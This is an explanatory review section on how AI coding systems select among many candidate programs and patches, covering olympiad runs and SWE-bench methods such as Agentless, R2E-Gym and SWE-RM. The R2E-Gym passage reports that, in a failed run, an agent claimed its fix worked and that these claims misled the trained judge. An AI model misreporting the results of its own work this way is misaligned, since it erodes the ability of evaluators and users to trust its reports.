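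Outside contests, programmers rarely have a grader that can score 50 attempts against the right answers. These results show how much a system can gain from reliable feedback, but they are weak evidence of how well it would do with only its own tests.

### The 2026 olympiad

In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during the IOI itself, before the problems became public. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, but it followed the contestants' rules on time, internet access and submissions. The system scored 535.4 points. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 (also reported in People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

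For this contest, the researchers added execution-based selection to the last round. The first four rounds worked as before, with 200 candidates and ten submissions per problem. In the fifth, the model wrote 1,000 candidates and the system ran them on 100 valid generated inputs. The model also wrote a scoring script based on the problem's subtasks, and the system submitted the ten programs that the script ranked highest.

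The researchers also accepted weaker candidates so that they could generate the large pools within the contest's time limit. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision, together with other changes to how the model ran, made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. They used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once.

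The final score cannot show whether the execution-based ranking helped. After the contest, the researchers ran the standard five-round method without that ranking five times on the same problems. It scored between 495.0 and 545.8 points, with an average of 521.72. The live score was 13.7 points above that average but well within the range, and the live system also drew more candidates in the last round. The lowest of the five scores was slightly below the best human's, so another run on the day might not have come first.

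Scores from runs of the same method differed by as much as 50 points, which indicates how noisy contest results are. With only six problems, solving one more large subtask can move a system past many contestants. A single live score can show that a system is strong, but confirming a difference of 10 or 20 points between two selection methods would take many repeated runs.

### Contest winners with undisclosed methods

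The developers of the highest-placed systems have often published the least about how those systems choose programs. OpenAI's score of 533.29 at the 2025 IOI would have placed sixth, but the company did not publish its sampling or selection method. Its system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), that system was an ensemble of general reasoning models. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions.

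In 2026, OpenAI entered an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan. Its system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the human runner-up. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that there were two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The system kept using computation well after its first answers, taking about three hours and several failed attempts to solve one problem.

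The OpenAI researcher Borys Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with "a small harness" to increase computation during the contest. He also said that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. The rapid change suggests that the models improved. But the result isn't evidence for any particular kind of reranking, because the harness might have sampled many candidates, run tests, compared outputs or given the model more time to think.

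OpenAI also won AtCoder's heuristic division, where programs compete to find good solutions to an open-ended task rather than a single correct answer. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reports a similar win in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, where its agent used several models and $1,300 of computation to beat 804 human participants. Selection is easier in this kind of contest because a system can score its own candidates on sample inputs and keep the best without knowing the right answer.

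Some of the newest models solve very hard contest problems in one attempt. In *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), the Chinese news site 网易 published an informal test on a Codeforces problem from 21 November 2026 that only one of 519 contestants had solved. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each produced a program in about 15 minutes, without internet access. The testers compared the programs with a brute-force program on small inputs and with each other on six large ones, and found no differences. This is good evidence that the answers are right, but the testers didn't submit the programs to Codeforces, so they might still fail the official tests.

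Claude Opus 5.5 received the same problem with its tools switched off. It used about 44,000 tokens to think, then returned a command to write and run a brute-force program, apparently to check its idea, and submitted no solution. With working tools, it would have run that check within the same attempt. A single attempt by a recent model can therefore include testing that o1-ioi's designers had to build around thousands of samples. As a result, the number of candidates is an increasingly poor measure of how much checking a system has done.

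## Results on bug fixes in real code repositories

A programmer fixing a bug usually changes a few lines in a project of many thousands, rather than writing a whole program as in a contest. Each candidate is therefore a patch, a set of edits to existing files. Most research on choosing between patches uses the bug reports, or issues, in SWE-bench.

### How choosing a patch differs from choosing a short program

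Patches are expensive to produce because an agent can take 30 or 40 turns to write one. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that SWE-agent, an early agent, used almost 500,000 tokens per issue with GPT-4o, at a cost of $2.53. Researchers therefore tend to choose among a few dozen patches instead of thousands.

Most projects already have tests. Those that pass before a change and should still pass afterwards are called regression tests, and a system can run them on every patch without writing new ones. They can show that a patch broke something else, but they usually can't show that it fixed the reported bug, because they already passed with the bug present. Confirming the fix requires a reproduction test, which fails on the current code and passes once the bug is gone. Since the issue is new, nobody has written one, so the model has to write it from the report.

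Comparing outputs is also harder than in programming contests, where a system can feed the same input to every candidate. A patch might change a database query, an error message or a plot, and triggering the bug may take a page of set-up code. Patches behave alike on most inputs that don't trigger the bug, so random inputs would put nearly all of them in one cluster. The systems below instead compare the text of patches, run tests on them or have a model judge them.

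### Agentless: regression tests, a reproduction test and a vote

Agentless does not use an agent. GPT-4o picks out suspicious files in the project, then classes and functions within them, then places to edit. It chooses places to edit four times and writes ten patches for each set, 40 in all.

The model also writes 40 scripts that try to reproduce the bug. A script must print "Issue reproduced" when it runs on the original code, and Agentless discards those that don't. It keeps the most common of the remaining scripts as the reproduction test. It then chooses a patch as follows:

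1. Run the project's own tests on the original code and keep those that pass. The model removes any that a correct fix might have to break.
2. Run the remaining regression tests on every patch, and keep the patches with the fewest failures.
3. Run the reproduction test on these, and keep the patches for which it prints "Issue resolved". If there are none, ignore the test.
4. Strip out differences in spacing and comments, and return the patch that occurs most often.

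Xia and colleagues measured what each step added on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite:

| Selection | Issues resolved | Added cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only | 77 (25.7%) | $0.00 |
| Regression tests, then vote | 81 (27.0%) | $0.01 |
| Regression and reproduction tests, then vote | 96 (32.0%) | $0.25 |
| Any of the 40 patches (coverage) | 126 (42.0%) | |

The reproduction tests contributed most of the gain, although most of them were wrong. Agentless found a test for 213 issues, but when Xia and colleagues ran these tests on the developers' fixes, only 94 printed "Issue resolved". Some issue descriptions don't contain enough information to tell what the fixed program should do.

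The fallback in the third step limited the harm from bad tests. A test that every patch fails has no effect, like the harmless wrong tests in CodeT's pools. A bad test can cause the system to choose a wrong patch only if that patch passes it and the correct ones fail.

Letting the model choose which regression tests to drop worked nearly as well as using SWE-bench's own list of tests that still pass after the true fix. Agentless resolved 96 issues with the model's choices and would have resolved 98 with the list, which systems are not supposed to use.

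Sampling more patches stopped improving results at about 40. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the vote, since a few late patches can rarely overturn a majority. The vote also compares patches only as text, so it counts two correct patches separately if they solve the problem in different ways. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, still uses Agentless's stages of localisation, repair and patch validation, with a simpler search for the right files.

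### CodeMonkeys: every run writes a test

Agentless relies on a single reproduction test for each issue, while CodeMonkeys, a 2025 system that Iyengar cites as an example of choosing among many runs, collects many tests. In each run, the model writes a patch and a test for it. The system then runs the tests on the patches from all the runs and uses the results as votes, much as CodeT does with short programs. Finally, the model examines the leading patches more closely and picks one.

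At least one patch was correct for 69.8% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the system returned a correct one for 57.4%. It therefore chose correctly on about 82% of the issues that had a correct patch. Agentless did so on 76%, but the two systems used different models, issues and pools of patches, so the difference is weak evidence about their selection rules.

The whole experiment cost $2,292, or about $4.60 per issue. Writing patches took 60% of that, writing tests 19% and the final selection stage 6%. Finding the relevant files accounted for most of the rest.

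### R2E-Gym: tests against a judge

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared choosing fixes by running tests with choosing them using a trained judge that doesn't run code. They trained a 32-billion-parameter open model to fix bugs and ran it 26 times on each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A single run resolved 34.4% of the issues, and at least one of the 26 runs succeeded on 64.4%.

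They trained a second agent to write the tests. It explores the project, reads the existing tests and writes a script of ten new ones. A patch earned one point for each new test it passed, but only if it was among those that did best on the regression tests. They trained the judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, on successful and failed runs. It reads the issue, the complete log of the agent's run and the final patch, then predicts whether the patch is correct. The patch's score is the probability the judge gives to "yes".

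Used alone, the two methods did almost equally well but failed for different reasons. The tests selected a correct patch for 43.7% of issues and the judge for 42.8%, and both rates levelled off well before the 26th run.

For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed even on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the developers' fix, mainly because the tests themselves had bugs. Toxic tests, which favour wrong patches, were rare overall but made up to 10% of the tests for a few issues.

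The judge gives a continuous score, so it seldom produces ties, but an agent's confident claims can mislead it. In one failed run, the passages that received most of the judge's attention were the agent's own statements that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. When Jain and colleagues trained judges on less information, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6% with only the patch, and to 41.4% with everything except the agent's written thoughts. These figures suggest that the rest of the log mattered more than the thoughts, although Jain and colleagues stress the judge's reliance on the thoughts. The rest of the log includes the commands the agent ran and their results, so even a judge that runs nothing has some evidence from execution.

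To combine the methods, Jain and colleagues added the two scores:

score = number of generated tests passed + judge's probability

The rule considers only the patches that the judge ranks highest. Because the probability lies between 0 and 1, adding it to the number of tests passed mostly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number. Suppose patches A and B each pass eight tests, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, while patch C passes nine with a probability of 0.1. If only the judge's top two patches are eligible, C is excluded and A's total of 8.9 beats B's 8.6. Without that restriction, C would win with 9.1, and its lead could be due to a single toxic test.

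| How the system chose among 26 patches | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| One run, no choice | 34.4% |
| Judge only | 42.8% |
| Regression and generated tests only | 43.7% |
| Judge and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Judge and tests, with Agentless's reproduction tests | 48.8% |
| Judge and tests, with the testing agent's tests | 51.0% |
| Coverage | 64.4% |

Combining the tests with the judge closed 55% of the gap between one run and coverage, compared with about 30% for either method alone. Regression tests, which require no model calls to write, accounted for more than half of the gain from adding tests to the judge. Choosing only among the candidates the judge rated highest added 1.2 points, or six issues, which is small enough to be chance.

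In the same experiment, generating 21 patches instead of 16 raised accuracy from 47.6% to 48.4%, while keeping 16 patches and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. Running the testing agent is also usually much cheaper than generating patches.

### SWE-RM: the case for a better judge

The judge in R2E-Gym was small and trained on the runs of one project. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue that tests are a weaker basis than a judge, because they only pass or fail and good ones are scarce. Their judge uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. They trained it on runs by Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models, and compared it with earlier selectors on 32 runs per issue in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, a 2025 system, extends both of R2E-Gym's methods, and R2E-Gym's judge followed the one in SWE-Gym.

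| Selector | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | not reported | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Tests, as in Agentless | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| Tests, DeepSWE | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| Judge, SWE-Gym | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| Judge, DeepSWE | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| Judge, SWE-RM | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the strongest model, three of the four older selectors did worse than a single run, even though they had 32 patches to choose from. The same pattern appeared with GPT-5 on Verilog. SWE-RM instead gained 7.6 points.

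Part of its advantage may be that it can read whole runs. Most earlier judges handled about 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs fit within that limit. When Shum and colleagues raised their judge's limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, the accuracy of the selected runs rose from 67.4% to 74.4%.

SWE-RM may also have benefited from having runs by Qwen3-Coder models in its training data. It beat the next-best selector by 7.4 and 7.0 points on those models, and by 4.2 points on OpenHands-LM, which supplied no training runs. The smaller lead is still substantial, and it is better evidence of how SWE-RM would do with an unfamiliar model.

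Accuracy generally rose with the number of runs when there were more than 20,000 training examples, but it could fall when there were fewer than 5,000, because a single wrong patch that scores too high can be chosen over a correct one.

Shum and colleagues also measured AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random successful run above a random failed one. On runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-Gym's judge had an AUC of 0.776 and SWE-RM 0.783, yet the runs they selected were correct 51.2% and 62.0% of the time. One likely reason is that this AUC pools runs from all 500 issues. A judge can get a high AUC by recognising easy issues, but to select a patch it must compare patches for the same issue. Iyengar found that R2E-Gym's judge had an AUC of 0.79 across issues but 0.75 among runs for the same issue.

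These results do not show that tests are unnecessary. SWE-RM learned from runs that its developers had labelled by running tests, and it reads logs that contain the results of commands. The comparison also leaves out the option that worked best in R2E-Gym, a judge combined with tests. Shum and colleagues did combine SWE-RM with tests as a reward for training an agent, and the agent resolved 54.8% of issues in a single run, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from tests alone.

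### Scores that laboratories obtained with several attempts

AI companies have used these methods to report higher scores for their own models. OpenAI used Agentless to report SWE-bench results for GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, from May 2025, gives each model a score for a standard attempt and a "high compute" score. For the high compute score, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The procedure used no hidden tests. Anthropic described the same procedure when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

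| Model | One attempt | Chosen from several | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 points |

Selection reduced each model's failures by between a fifth and just over a quarter. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it sampled, so the gain can't be weighed against the number of extra model calls. It also did not publish coverage or the separate effects of the regression tests and the scoring model. The procedure resembles R2E-Gym's in combining a judge with regression tests, but it does not use generated reproduction tests. For Sonnet 4.5, however, the prompt for a standard attempt already included an instruction to write its own tests first.

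Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the practice arguably misleading, because users had no access to the version that earned the higher scores. A company with enough money could build something similar. Trae, which makes an AI coding tool, reported first place on SWE-bench Verified with a system that generated patches with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, filtered them with regression tests and had another agent select one.

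Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare because laboratories sometimes leave out some of the issues. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI evaluated GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 issues, and Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that scored 75% on the 477 issues and failed the other 23 would score about 3.5 points lower on the full set, a difference almost as large as Sonnet 4.5's gain from several attempts.

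It is unclear whether laboratories still report such scores in 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* mentions parallel computation only for an engineering exam, and describes the SWE-bench results by how much effort the model spent. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 81.42% in February 2026, excluding results from parallel sampling. That is within a point of the score Sonnet 4.5 reached by choosing from several attempts. The benchmark is now nearly saturated, so selection can add little to such scores.

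### What a resolved issue leaves out

All these percentages depend on hidden tests, which can be too weak. Researchers who generated extra tests for SWE-bench found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that had counted as correct. Correcting these errors changed 18 places in the ranking of systems on SWE-bench Lite and 11 on Verified. A trained judge can repeat such errors, because its training labels count any patch that passed the tests as correct.

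Hidden tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed, so a selector may get no credit for choosing a correct fix. Xia and colleagues classified the issues in SWE-bench Lite by hand and found that 10.0% lacked necessary information, 5.0% suggested a misleading solution, and 4.3% contained the exact patch in their descriptions. After they removed these groups, Agentless resolved 33.7% of the remaining 249 issues, close to its 32.0% on the full benchmark.

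Known solutions in training data are harder to correct for. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, rate the risk of contamination in SWE-bench Verified as high and describe the benchmark as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. Memorised fixes raise the score of a single attempt, but they could also make a selector look better than it is. If several runs recall the same fix, it will win a vote, and a judge whose underlying model was trained on the fix may recognise it without assessing it. Jain and colleagues excluded the benchmark's projects from their own training data, but that doesn't remove them from the data the underlying models had already been trained on. Neither voting nor judging would benefit from memorised fixes on a company's private code.

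Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, also apply standards that no test measures. Suppose a function crashes when it receives an empty list. One patch handles the empty list properly, and another catches every error and returns nothing. If the tests check only that the crash is gone, both patches pass, but the second would hide future bugs, so a careful maintainer would reject it. Maintainers may also refuse a working patch because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. A judge that reads the patch could in principle detect such problems, but R2E-Gym's and SWE-RM's judges were trained on labels based on test results, which would mark both patches as correct.
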